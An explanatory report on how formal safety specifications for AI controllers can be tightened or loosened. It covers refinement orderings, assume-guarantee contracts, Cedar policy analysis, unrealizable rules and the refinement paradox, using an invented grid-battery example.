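# Asymmetry between tightening and loosening a formal AI safety specification

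## What it means to tighten or loosen an AI safety specification

A formal AI safety specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours of an AI system are allowed and which are forbidden. A behaviour is one possible sequence of the system's states and actions over time. For a system that runs a pumping station, one behaviour would be a year of water levels and valve commands, and another would be the same year with one valve opening an hour later.

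People who agree on a specification will want to change it later, because conditions have changed or they made a mistake. A change is a *tightening* if it rules out some behaviours the specification allowed and allows no new ones. It is a *loosening*, or relaxation, if the specification still allows everything it did before and also allows new behaviours. Some changes rule out some behaviours and allow others. The parties can use the same procedure for every change, or they can make one direction harder than the other, which is the asymmetry in this report's title. For example, they might let a majority add a restriction but require everyone's consent to remove one.

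### Guaranteed safe AI

Engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argued that powerful AI systems need them too, because testing can find unsafe behaviour but cannot show that none is left. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. They used the name *guaranteed safe AI* for a family of approaches that aim to build a quantitative guarantee from three parts.

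The *world model* is a mathematical description of the system's environment and of how the system's outputs change it. It has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where its designers are unsure, it should include too many possibilities rather than too few, if feasible. People are especially hard to model, so the authors suggest specifying a range of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the guarantee to hold for each.

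The *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything humans might want in any context. Hand-written rules for a few tractable properties are at level 3. They use "safety" more loosely than formal methods specialists do, to cover the most important requirements for correct behaviour, whatever their kind.

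The *verifier* is the procedure that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model or a bound on the probability that it fails to. Ad hoc testing is near the bottom of the paper's scale for verifiers. At level 9, the verifier gives a sound bound, meaning that the true probability of failure is no higher than the bound.

All of this holds relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification over n steps will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With hourly steps and an error rate of one in a million, that comes to about 99% over 10,000 hours. People can therefore weaken the protection without changing the specification, by adopting a more optimistic world model or accepting a weaker verifier.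 Tightening and loosening are changes to the specification, with the world model and verifier held fixed.

### ARIA's programme and its change of direction

David Dalrymple, the first author, was then directing a programme to build such systems at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of ambitious research. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's first thesis, described a "gatekeeper". AI models would help human experts to write the world model and the specification. Other models would train a controller and search for a proof that it stays within the specification, and a small proof-checker, itself formally verified, would confirm the proof before the controller went live. He gave this example of a specification, here in words:

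P(someone comes to harm with the AI in control who would not have come to harm had the AI done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

Lowering an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ tightens the specification, and raising it to 10⁻³ loosens it. A bound like this applies to the whole spread of behaviours a controller might produce, whereas a rule such as "never open both valves" applies to each behaviour separately. The direction of a change is as clear for the bound as for the rule, since any controller that satisfies the bound of 10⁻⁵ also satisfies the bound of 10⁻⁴.

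Dalrymple expected specifications to change often. He placed them in a version control system, software that programmers use to track edits, and wanted humans to audit every patch. He did not distinguish patches that add restrictions from patches that remove them.

ARIA put £59 million behind the programme and has since redirected it. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so ARIA had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning strand. Many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive anyway, he said. Nora Ammann later took over as director. In the second thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she explained how the strand's £18 million would be spent on modelling and verification tools, and judged that timely international consensus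 on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The applications of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now centre on cybersecurity. According to the programme page, the agency dropped a planned funding round for cyber-physical systems, which include power grids. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that test whether AI can help prove that production-grade software and hardware are secure. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann still lists grid balancing among the uses of the toolkit, and she kept a strand of social research on how the people affected by a specification should shape it.

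### Why several parties would set one specification

A method for building systems that provably obey any specification would work just as well for a specification on which some of the people affected had no say. Dalrymple called this a substantial risk of his own approach. The definition of guaranteed safe AI therefore includes a condition on where the specification comes from. It should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally settled through collective deliberation. Dalrymple and colleagues also saw a practical benefit, because parties who distrust one another can all inspect the same specification and check the same proof, much as the parties to nuclear treaties have relied on being able to verify each other's conduct.

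Agreeing on what a specification should contain is harder. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) treats disagreement over how AI systems should behave as having no fundamental solution, and recommends work on procedures for managing it that people accept as fair, as they do voting.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals issued in October 2024, offered £3.4 million for research that included ways to let representative groups deliberate about specifications and risk thresholds, and bargaining methods for cases where stakeholders' goals and tolerance for risk are irreconcilable. The call also covered *societal risk curves*, which engineers in nuclear energy and aviation use to plot how often accidents occur against how many people they kill. Such a curve can serve as a specification of acceptable risk. If a new curve lies below the old one throughout,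 the change is a tightening. If the new curve is stricter about large accidents but more lenient about small ones, the two curves cross and the change is mixed.

One of the six teams on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* list of grant-holders, led by Markus Brill, works on combining people's safety preferences. The team works in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups can make decisions based on their members' preferences. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026), which Brill co-wrote, examines which options a society should consent to. One of its examples is an energy grid whose operators must decide what an autonomous system may do without human approval. The paper proposes three grounds for withholding consent: too few people support the option, it disproportionately disadvantages a minority, or a clearly better option exists. Counting approvals captures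 only the first. It cannot distinguish mild objections scattered across the population from the objections of a cohesive group that ranks the option near the bottom.

*Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) considers a more demanding case, in which a system goes live only if every stakeholder finds it acceptable by their own minimum standard. These standards can conflict. If there are two options and two stakeholders each insist on a different one at least 60% of the time, no mixture satisfies both. Mixing sometimes helps, as in an example with three stakeholders and three options where each option on its own is unacceptable to at least one stakeholder, but everyone accepts a mixture that uses them 25%, 60% and 15% of the time. Where no acceptable mixture exists, the paper recommends redesigning the options, for instance by adding a safeguard,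 since more searching will not find a compromise. It also observes that people commonly judge a proposal against what is already in place. When parties revise a specification, that reference point is the existing version.

### A battery controller with three rules

For example, an AI controller might decide when each battery on a regional power grid charges and when it feeds power back. Three parties set its specification: a grid operator that has to keep the network stable, a hospital trust that needs uninterrupted power, and a consumer body that wants low bills. They agree on three rules.

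- R1: battery charge never falls below 20%.
- R2: grid frequency leaves its safe band at most once in 10,000 hours.
- R3: hospitals always have a power supply.

Grid frequency is the rate at which the alternating current cycles, and it drifts when supply and demand are out of balance. R1 and R3 each forbid an event entirely. R2 permits excursions at a stated rate, and a history with two in the same 10,000 hours (just under fourteen months) breaks it. The world model would describe demand, weather, line faults and battery ageing. The verifier would have to show that the controller follows all three rules in that model, or bound the probability that it breaks one.

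The example is invented, though researchers are working on systems much like it. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project that grew out of ARIA's programme, aims to coordinate batteries, electric vehicles and heat pumps on the British grid. A central dispatcher can't handle millions of such devices, so the team uses reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) to train many AI agents to coordinate them. The team reports that system operators aren't adopting the method because it lacks safety guarantees.

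Raising the floor in R1 from 20% to 30% is a tightening. A winter evening when a battery runs down to 25% met the old rule but breaks the new one, and the new rule permits nothing that the old one forbade. Lowering the floor to 10% is a loosening, because the evening at 25% remains acceptable and an evening at 15% becomes acceptable. The direction of a change is easy to see when only one number differs, but more complicated changes need a general test. Computer scientists use *refinement*, the relation that holds when one specification allows everything that another allows.

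### How strict the rules are and how hard they are to change

Suppose the hospital trust wants the floor at 30%, to keep more in reserve for a blackout, and the operator wants it at 10%, to have more energy for the evening peak. In arguing about this, they could easily confuse two matters that are better kept separate.

The parties to a specification must decide how strict the rules should be and how hard it should be to change them in each direction. Whether 20% is the right floor, or one excursion in 10,000 hours is too many, depends on facts about blackouts, batteries and prices, and on how much risk each party will bear. The procedure for changing the rules sets how many parties must agree, what evidence a proposer must bring, and how long everyone must wait. The parties can settle this procedure today without knowing what floor they will want in five years.

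How strict the floor is and how hard it is to change are separate choices. The three parties could adopt a strict floor of 30% and let any two of them raise or lower it, or adopt a lenient floor of 10% and require unanimity for every change. Someone who thinks 20% is too cautious may still want loosening to be difficult because they fear a rushed decision in a cold winter. Someone who thinks 20% is too lax may want changes in both directions to be easy so that the floor can be raised soon.

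On procedure the possible answers are that loosening should be harder, that both directions should be equally hard, or that tightening should be harder. In terms of votes among the three parties, they might look like this:

| Procedure | Consent needed to raise the floor to 30% | Consent needed to lower the floor to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Loosening harder | Two parties | All three |
| Both equal | Two parties | Two parties |
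| Tightening harder | All three | Two parties |

Suppose the operator persuades the consumer body to join it in voting to lower the floor from 20% to 10%, and the hospital trust votes against. The floor falls if the procedure is the same in both directions or if tightening is harder. If loosening is harder, the floor stays at 20%, and the trust effectively has a veto over loosening. Now suppose the consumer body sides with the trust instead, and the two vote to raise the floor to 30% against the operator. The floor rises if the procedure is the same in both directions or if loosening is harder, and it stays at 20% if tightening is harder.

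A rule can treat tightening and loosening equally and still make both difficult. If the parties required unanimity in both directions, neither of these votes would change anything. The parties can also make one direction harder without requiring more votes for it. They could let two parties decide every change but require a longer notice period, a trial run or stronger evidence in one direction only. A *ratchet* is any rule that lets commitments move only in one direction, or more easily in one direction than the other.

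## How refinement orderings classify a change

To decide whether a change tightens or loosens a specification, the parties have to compare what the two versions allow. The usual method represents each version by the set of all behaviours it allows, S for the current specification and S′ for the proposed one. For the battery controller, a member of S is a complete history of charge levels, frequencies and hospital supplies in which R1, R2 and R3 all hold. S′ *refines* S if every behaviour in S′ is also in S, written S′ ⊆ S.

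*A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) uses this definition for the electronics in cars and aircraft, where different suppliers design parts that have to work together. In its model, a run assigns a history to every variable, and one implementation refines another if both use the same variables and every run of the first is also a run of the second. For specifications written as logical formulas, the same relation is implication. *Layering Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design* (Filippidis and Murray, 2018) explains that in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, S′ refines S if the formula for S′ implies the formula for S.

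Refinement is a *partial order* on these sets. Every specification refines itself, and two specifications that refine each other allow exactly the same behaviours. If S″ refines S′ and S′ refines S, then S″ refines S, so a series of tightenings is itself a tightening. The order is only partial because in some pairs neither specification refines the other.

Two questions are enough to classify any change. Here are the possible answers, with examples that start from R1's floor of 20%.

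| Does S′ allow anything that S forbids? | Does S′ forbid anything that S allows? | Outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equivalent | "Batteries are never more than 80% empty" |
| No | Yes | Tighter | A floor of 30% |
| Yes | No | Looser | A floor of 10% |
| Yes | Yes | Incomparable | A floor of 30% in winter and 10% in summer |

A "yes" needs only one behaviour as evidence. A "no" is a claim about every behaviour there could be, so it needs a proof.

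### Splitting a mixed change

The seasonal floor is a mixed change. It forbids charge from falling to 25% on a January evening, which the old rule allowed, and it allows a fall to 15% on a July afternoon, which the old rule forbade. If winter and summer each last six months, the average floor is still 20%, but that doesn't affect the classification.

The parties can split any mixed change into a tightening and a loosening. They first adopt "S and S′", which allows only the behaviours that both versions allow, so this step can only remove behaviours from S. They then move from "S and S′" to S′, which can only add behaviours. For the seasonal floor, the intermediate version takes the higher floor in each season, 30% in winter and 20% in summer. The second step lowers the summer floor to 10%. If the parties have made loosening harder than tightening, they can raise the winter floor by the ordinary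 procedure and need the stricter procedure only to lower the summer floor.

"S and S′" is the loosest specification that refines both versions, so the tightening removes only the behaviours that S′ forbids. The loosening adds exactly the behaviours that S′ allows and S forbade. A new permission therefore has to go through the stricter procedure even if it is bundled with many new restrictions.

Making the change in two steps is risky if it was a bargain. Suppose the grid operator accepted a higher winter floor in return for a lower summer one. Once the winter floor has gone up, the hospital trust could refuse to lower the summer floor and keep both restrictions. To prevent this, the parties could agree that neither half takes effect without the other. The whole bargain would then depend on the stricter procedure, although only the summer floor needs examining under it. Bringing in both halves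 together also helps when "S and S′" is too strict for any controller to meet.

### Contracts with assumptions

Engineers often make a rule conditional on the environment. Suppose the parties had written R1 as "if demand stays below 900 MW, then battery charge never falls below 20%". This is an *assume-guarantee contract*. It consists of an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G about the system, each of which is a set of behaviours. A controller with behaviours M satisfies the contract if

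M ∩ A ⊆ G

The contract requires the guarantee to hold whenever the assumption holds. It therefore allows every behaviour that keeps charge above the floor, and also every behaviour in which demand reaches 900 MW, regardless of the batteries' charge.

Replacing 900 MW with 800 MW loosens the contract, although it looks like an extra restriction. The lower limit restricts the assumption, which weakens the promise. If demand peaks at 850 MW and charge falls to 15%, the controller has broken the old contract but not the new one. Every behaviour that breaks the new contract also breaks the old one.

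Benveniste and colleagues give the rule for comparing contracts. A contract (A′, G′) refines a contract (A, G) if

A ⊆ A′ and G′ ⊆ G

The refined contract assumes less and guarantees more than the original. This relation is called *dominance*, and any implementation of the dominating contract also satisfies the original.

The rule works only if the guarantees are in a standard form. R1's guarantee for days above 900 MW does not affect which controllers satisfy R1, so two contracts can have different guarantees but allow the same controllers. To remove this ambiguity, engineers *saturate* the guarantee by adding every behaviour in which the assumption fails. Lowering the limit to 800 MW then shrinks the assumption and enlarges the saturated guarantee, and both changes count as loosening.

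The saturated guarantee already describes what the controller may do, but refinement also compares the assumptions because a contract is a promise to people outside the system too. A factory that planned its evening shift around the 900 MW limit loses something when the limit falls to 800 MW. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) derives the refinement rule from a more general definition, under which one contract refines another if all its implementations also implement the other and it accepts every environment that the other accepts.

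A change to a contract can also be mixed. Suppose the parties raise the limit to 1,000 MW and lower the floor to 10%. Charge may no longer fall to 5% on a day that peaks at 950 MW, but it may now fall to 15% on a day that peaks at 850 MW. The change can still be split into a tightening and a loosening, but the intermediate contract now combines the two assumptions with "or" and the two saturated guarantees with "and". This sets a floor of 20% on days that peak below 900 MW and 10% on days that peak between 900 and 1,000 MW. Moving from the old contract to the intermediate one is a tightening, because the old contract set no floor for the second kind of day. The remaining step is a loosening, which lowers the floor from 20% to 10% on days that peak below 900 MW.

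### Probability bounds

A bound on probability applies to controllers, not to single behaviours, so one bound refines another if every controller that meets the first also meets the second. For a fixed event, as in Dalrymple's example, the lower bound is the tighter one. If the event changes too, the lower bound may not be tighter. Suppose the old rule limits the chance of charge falling below 20% in a year to 1 in 1,000, and the new rule limits the chance of it falling below 10% to 1 in 10,000. The new limit is ten times lower, but the event is narrower. A controller that lets charge fall to 15% in one year out of a hundred, and never lower, fails the old rule and passes the new one. A controller that lets charge fall to 5% in one year out of 2,000, and otherwise keeps it above 20%, passes the old rule and fails the new one. Neither rule refines the other, so the change is mixed. The bound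 P(E) ≤ p is always at least as strict as P(F) ≤ q if p is no larger than q and every behaviour in F is also in E.

### Loosening through the world model

A more optimistic world model can let more controllers pass R2, the limit of one frequency excursion in 10,000 hours.

Suppose the parties accept a controller if its chance of breaking R2 in a given 10,000 hours is at most 1%. Their world model has ten line faults in that period, and with a certain controller each fault has an independent 2% chance of pushing the frequency out of its band. The chance of two or more excursions is then

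1 − 0.98¹⁰ − 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ ≈ 1.6%

and the controller fails. Someone now revises the world model to have five faults. The chance drops to about 0.4%, and the same controller passes. The revision might be perfectly sound, for instance because the operator has replaced its oldest lines. Sound or not, it has had the effect of a loosening, since the parties now accept controllers that they used to reject, and R2 reads exactly as before.

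The world model also determines what the words in a rule refer to. If it switches from recording the frequency every second to recording one-minute averages, a ten-second excursion may disappear from the record, and R2 would no longer count it. Governments that promise emission cuts against a projected baseline can get a similar effect by raising the projection.

The same dependence appears in software that controls who may use what. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language that Amazon Web Services uses for such rules. Each application has a *schema*, which lists its kinds of users, resources and actions, and serves as a small world model when two policies are compared. In one example, a site that hosts code has two versions of its policy. One has separate rules that let people write to a repository and triage its issues, and the other has a single rule that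 lists both actions. The versions are equivalent until someone adds a new action to the schema as a subtype of writing. The rule with the list then covers the new action and the separate rules don't, even though nobody has edited either version.

A proposal to change the world model therefore needs its own comparison of which controllers pass before and after the change. Otherwise, a party that cannot get R2 loosened through the stricter procedure could seek the same result by disputing the world model's assumptions about line faults.

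### Cedar Analysis

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool AWS built to classify changes to Cedar policies automatically. A Cedar policy set consists of rules that permit or forbid requests. A request specifies who wants to do what to which resource, and in what context. Cedar denies any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.

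1. The user supplies the old policy set, the new one and the schema. The schema fixes the range of possible requests.
2. A compiler translates each policy set into a logical formula that is true of exactly the requests the set permits. AWS wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language that doubles as a proof assistant, and proved the translation correct.
3. An SMT solver compares the formulas. This is a program that decides whether any values make a formula about numbers, strings and similar data true. It looks for a request that one policy set permits and the other denies, in each direction. If it finds one, that request is a concrete example of the difference. If there is none, it proves that there is none.
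4. The tool reports one of four results for each combination of user type, action and resource type: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable.

The solver covers all requests, whereas ordinary tests cover only a sample. Cutler and colleagues found that translating and solving took 75 milliseconds on average for the policies of three example applications.

AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing application. The application's original policy has a single rule, which lets users view and comment on their own photos and on anyone's PNG or JPEG files that are not private. A developer splits this into three shorter rules for readability, intending no change in permissions. Owners may view and comment on their photos, everyone may view and comment on PNG and JPEG files, and nobody may view or comment on private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive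 for both actions, because the third rule overrides the first and stops owners from viewing or commenting on their own private photos. The fix is to remove the third rule and add the exception for private files to the second, after which the tool reports that the two versions are equivalent.

The photo policy became tighter by accident, but a policy can also become looser through an edit that looks like a restriction. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example from a service for running AI agents, in which a gateway checks every tool call against Cedar policies. The agent may apply a bulk discount to orders of 50 items or more, unless the order includes limited-edition products. An administrator adds a condition to the exception, so it covers only limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. The policy is now longer, but the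 agent can discount an order for 73 limited-edition items, which it could not do before, and Cedar Analysis classes the new version as more permissive.

Narrowing an exception loosens a specification if the exception is to a permission, as here, and tightens it if the exception is to a prohibition. For example, if R1 let charge fall below 20% whenever the operator declared an emergency, also requiring the operator to warn the hospital trust would be a tightening.

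Deleting a rule does not reliably indicate the direction of a change either. Deleting R1 from the battery specification loosens it, because the specification allows whatever its rules do not forbid. In Cedar, which denies whatever its rules do not permit, deleting a permission can only tighten the policy. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark of whether teams of AI agents stay within what the user authorised, avoids the problem by requiring exactly one rule for every tool. A policy disables a tool by marking it "never" and keeping its rule. Each rule sets the scope within which agents may use the tool and one of three approval requirements: the user's original request is enough, further approval is needed, or use is never allowed. A new rule refines an old one if its scope is no wider and its approval requirement is no weaker. A rule with a narrower scope and a weaker approval requirement is incomparable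 with the old one.

Programs can also act on the result of a comparison. Progent, a permission system for AI agents, uses a check of this kind to distinguish updates that narrow an agent's permissions from those that widen them. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) uses one to help a language model write Cedar policies. The system first works out a *floor*, the requests the policy must permit, and a *ceiling*, the most it may permit. The model proposes a policy, the verifier compares it with both, and the model is told whether to tighten or loosen its draft, with an example of a request the draft got wrong. On 200 test cases with a reference policy, the system produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly.

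All these comparisons assume that the formal text correctly expresses what its writers intended. Vatsa and colleagues describe a music application in which band members may download the tracks on their band's album. If the schema records "band member" only as a role that a user has or lacks, a member of any band can download the album. No later check can detect the error, since every check uses the same vocabulary. The hospital trust would have the same problem if the world model's list of hospitals left out a clinic, because the clinic would remain unprotected even if the parties classified every change to R3 correctly.

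### When no program can settle the comparison

Cedar's designers could promise an answer to every comparison because they kept the language simple, for instance by leaving out general loops. Cutler and colleagues also had to take care with groups of users that contain other groups. Their compiler states that no group contains itself, but only for the finitely many groups that the policies in question can refer to. The more obvious approach, a statement about every possible group, would make the problem *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can solve every instance, and the solver may run out of time or return "unknown".

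More expressive languages lack this advantage. Rego, a widely used alternative to Cedar, builds on the logic language Datalog, and no algorithm can decide for every pair of Datalog programs whether they are equivalent. Specifications for physical systems are even harder to compare. Cedar evaluates each request separately, but R2 counts events over time. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for software agents, where rules about the order of actions or a running total require comparing whole histories of actions. A grid controller's histories also include continuously varying quantities such as charge and frequency. Refinement has the same definition for these histories, but there may be no general method of checking it.

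Benveniste and colleagues describe a partial method for checking refinement, which replaces contracts with simplified versions chosen so that a proof of refinement between the simplified versions carries over to the originals. If no proof is found, the originals may still be related by refinement, because the simplification may have removed detail that mattered. Testing can find a behaviour that disproves refinement, but it can never prove refinement. For some pairs of specifications, neither method gives an answer.

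In practice, then, there is a fifth outcome, "unknown", and the parties need to agree in advance how to treat it. If they have made loosening harder, a proposer who wants the easier procedure need only prove that S′ refines S. The parties could treat any change without such a proof as a possible loosening, but some real tightenings would then go through the harder procedure for lack of a proof. The opposite default would let some unrecognised loosenings through the easier procedure.

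### How much a change matters

Refinement gives the direction of a change but not its size. Lowering the floor from 20% to 19% is a loosening, and so is deleting the rule that hospitals always have power.

In *Quantifying Permissiveness of Access Control Policies*, Eiers, Sankaran and colleagues (2022) tried to measure the size of a change. Their tool, Quacky, translates two cloud-access policies into formulas and classifies them in the same four ways as Cedar Analysis. It then counts the requests, up to a maximum name length, that one policy allows and the other denies. They point out that a small edit might let in one more user or a thousand, and the four-way classification would be the same in both cases.

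In December 2021, AWS expanded the policy for its automated support systems and inadvertently included GetObject, an action that reads the contents of stored files. AWS removed the action after a bot that tracks policy changes published the new version on GitHub and several users raised concerns. Eiers and colleagues analysed simplified versions of these policies, in which the original allowed 24 actions, the faulty one 47 and the corrected one 46. The faulty and corrected versions are both more permissive than the original, so comparing each with the original gives the same classification.

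Quacky does distinguish them. It counted about 4.09 × 10¹³⁸ possible requests allowed by the original policy, 2.22 × 10²⁰⁵ by the faulty one and 1.78 × 10²⁰⁵ by the corrected one. GetObject accounts for a fifth of the requests the faulty policy allowed, but removing DescribeJob, another new action, would have left the total unchanged to three significant figures.

These numbers are hard to interpret because they cover every possible file name of up to 100 characters, and hardly any of those files exist. Users can supply a list of the files they have to narrow the count. A deeper problem is that a count gives every request the same weight. The GitHub users were worried because GetObject exposes the contents of files, and they would have had reason to worry even if it had added only a handful of requests.

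For incomparable policies, Eiers and colleagues suggest using the counts to determine which is objectively more permissive. Later evidence suggests the answer often depends on what one counts. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their online services. For each of several thousand tasks constructed from these tables, Xu found the smallest sets of permissions that would let an AI agent do the task. In 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft's service and about 3% of a comparable group on Google's, there were two or more smallest sets, each of which allowed something the others did not.

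Xu then ranked the permissions in each of these incomparable pairs by four measures of risk: how many operations the agent could perform, how many of them change data, how many services it could reach, and whether it gained administrative powers. Two of the measures gave opposite rankings for 29% of the Google pairs, and for 16% and 23% of the pairs in Microsoft's two main modes of access. For example, an agent that has to read the details of a project in Google's BigQuery database could hold either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations, 144 of which change data, and the other covers 565, 61 of which change data. Which permission is smaller depends on whether someone worries more about how much the agent can reach or about what it can alter.

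Microsoft's official risk ratings do not rank most incomparable pairs of permissions. Microsoft grades each permission from 1 to 4, and it gives both permissions the same grade in 67% of the incomparable pairs in one main mode and 74% in the other. In one such pair, one permission reaches 355 endpoints (the addresses at which software can call the service) and the other reaches 11.

Xu recommends that whoever approves a permission should see the alternatives, not just a score. The same advice applies to a mixed change to a specification. A solver can supply examples of what each version allows and the other forbids. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) presents PolicySummarizer, a tool that uses such examples to characterise the whole difference between two policies. For the seasonal floor, the three parties would see the January evenings they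 are about to forbid and the July afternoons they are about to allow. The hospital trust and the consumer body may well disagree about which matter more, and the refinement order does not settle that disagreement.

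## Why a tighter specification is not always safer or easier to meet

Adding a restriction to a specification can rule out useful behaviours, and it can leave a controller with rules that it cannot satisfy all at once. The usual reason for approving restrictions by an easier procedure is that a tightening allows nothing the old specification forbade, so it can seem harmless at worst.

### Safety and liveness

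In *Defining Liveness* (1985), Alpern and Schneider distinguished two kinds of requirement on a program. A *safety property* requires that some bad thing never happens. An execution that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and nothing later can undo the violation. A *liveness property* requires that some good thing eventually happens. No finite history can violate it, because the good thing may still happen. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite history α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

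Doing nothing is often enough to satisfy a safety property. In *Session 9 Liveness*, part of a TLA+ tutorial, Lamport gives the example of mutual exclusion, which requires that two processes never run a critical section of code at the same time. An algorithm in which no process ever enters its critical section trivially satisfies this requirement. Similarly, a controller that keeps the batteries full and never draws on them satisfies R1, the 20% floor on battery charge. It would still satisfy R1 if the floor were raised to 90%, but nobody would get any power from the batteries.

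R3 is different, because a line fault will cut off a hospital unless the controller sends it power. R3 is still a safety property by Alpern and Schneider's definition, since the first moment without power permanently violates it. A safety property can therefore require action if the environment would otherwise cause the bad thing. An idle controller satisfies every rule that only forbids actions of its own, but it violates R3. It probably violates R2 too, because frequency drifts when nobody corrects it.

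A liveness version of R3 would be "a hospital that loses power eventually gets it back". No finite blackout breaks this rule, so it gives patients little protection. Adding a ten-minute deadline makes it a safety property again.

If the parties had adopted R1 and forgotten R3, raising the floor would rule out some of the histories in which batteries keep a hospital running. Every remaining history would have been allowed before, but the controller would have fewer good options.

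Agents that learn by trial and error can also satisfy a safety rule by achieving very little. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. Two standard methods that build the oxygen limit into training produced agents that never ran out but scored about 20 points. Other agents had a *shield*, a program that overrides any proposed action that would break the formal rules. They also never ran out in training, and scored between 224 and 377.

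### Rules that no controller can meet

A specification is *unrealizable* if no controller can satisfy it in every situation the world model allows. Many behaviours may still satisfy it. Programs that build controllers from specifications treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the faults, weather and demand, and the controller responds. The specification is realizable if the controller has a strategy that satisfies it whatever the environment does. Very strict rules might be satisfied in a year without faults and still be unrealizable, because the controller cannot guarantee such a year.

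Suppose the batteries hold 100 MWh, the hospitals need 6 MW, and the world model allows blackouts of up to 12 hours in which the batteries are the hospitals' only supply. The hospitals use 72 MWh in the longest blackout. With a floor of 20%, full batteries can deliver 80 MWh, so R1 and R3 are compatible, provided the controller holds at least 92 MWh whenever a blackout could begin. With a floor of 30%, full batteries can deliver only 70 MWh, so 11 hours and 40 minutes into a 12-hour blackout the controller has to breach the floor or cut off the hospitals.

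The hospital trust wanted the higher floor because of blackouts, but R1 also applies during blackouts, so the change prevents the hospitals from using 10 MWh that they would otherwise have used in a blackout. A higher floor in normal operation and a lower one during blackouts would serve the trust better, but that is a mixed change.

Adding restrictions can't solve the problem. *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications* (2021) shows that an unrealizable specification stays unrealizable when guarantees are added. It defines a *core* as a set of guarantees that is unrealizable but becomes realizable if any one of them is removed. Here the 30% floor and R3 form a core, so dropping R2 would not make the specification realizable.

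The parties can weaken a guarantee or, as *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) explains, strengthen the assumptions about the environment. If they assume that no blackout lasts more than 11 hours, the hospitals need at most 66 MWh and the 30% floor is realizable. But the specification then guarantees nothing if a blackout lasts 12 hours, so the parties would have loosened R3 in order to tighten R1.

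If designers leave a conflict between rules in place, the controller may reach a state in which every action breaks a rule. Georgescu and colleagues tested this on a simulated mine pump. One rule requires the pump to run when water is high, and another requires it to stay off when methane is present, because pumping could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never coincide, but in deployment they did. One shield enforced both rules but let the agent's own choice through when no action satisfied both. Another responded to the conflict by rewriting the pumping rule to apply only when there was no methane. Success meant following the loosened rules. The second shield succeeded 100% of the time in both training and deployment. The first succeeded 100% of the time in training and 0% in deployment, even though the rules it was built to enforce were stricter than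 the ones it was scored on.

The team also wanted any high water to be cleared eventually. This liveness property made the specification unrealizable again, because methane might never disperse. They had to add an assumption that the mine would repeatedly be free of methane for two steps in a row, long enough to pump the water out.

A specification can sometimes be repaired without weakening its guarantees. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, discuss a component that gives two devices access to a shared data bus on a chip. It must eventually grant every request, never grant access to both devices at once, and never grant access while the bus is locked. The designers had assumed that the bus would never be locked. When that proved wrong, an earlier automatic method deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting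 access to a locked bus. Assuming instead that the bus always becomes available again would have been enough, and would have kept all the guarantees. In their five case studies, Georgescu and colleagues found repairs that kept every original guarantee.

### How a tightening can reveal a secret

Suppose a specification lets a hospital's batteries charge at either 1 a.m. or 4 a.m. on any night. Anyone with a meter on the local line can see which time the controller uses. If it chooses at random, they learn nothing about the hospital. Someone then proposes tightening the specification so that the batteries charge at 1 a.m. when the hospital expects high demand and at 4 a.m. when it expects low demand.

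The new specification is tighter because it allows only two of the four combinations of demand and charging time that the old one allowed. But an observer can now work out the hospital's demand from the charging time.

Computer scientists call this the *refinement paradox*. Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* illustrates it with a program that may set a visible variable to any value. One refinement of that program always copies a hidden variable into the visible one, which reveals the hidden value completely.

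Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain why this happens in *Hyperproperties*. Whether a behaviour reveals a secret depends on what else the system might have done. Charging at 1 a.m. when demand is high reveals the high demand only if the controller would never charge at 1 a.m. when demand is low. Finkbeiner (2025) makes the same point in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* about requirements on information flow, knowledge and robustness, which all involve comparing several executions.

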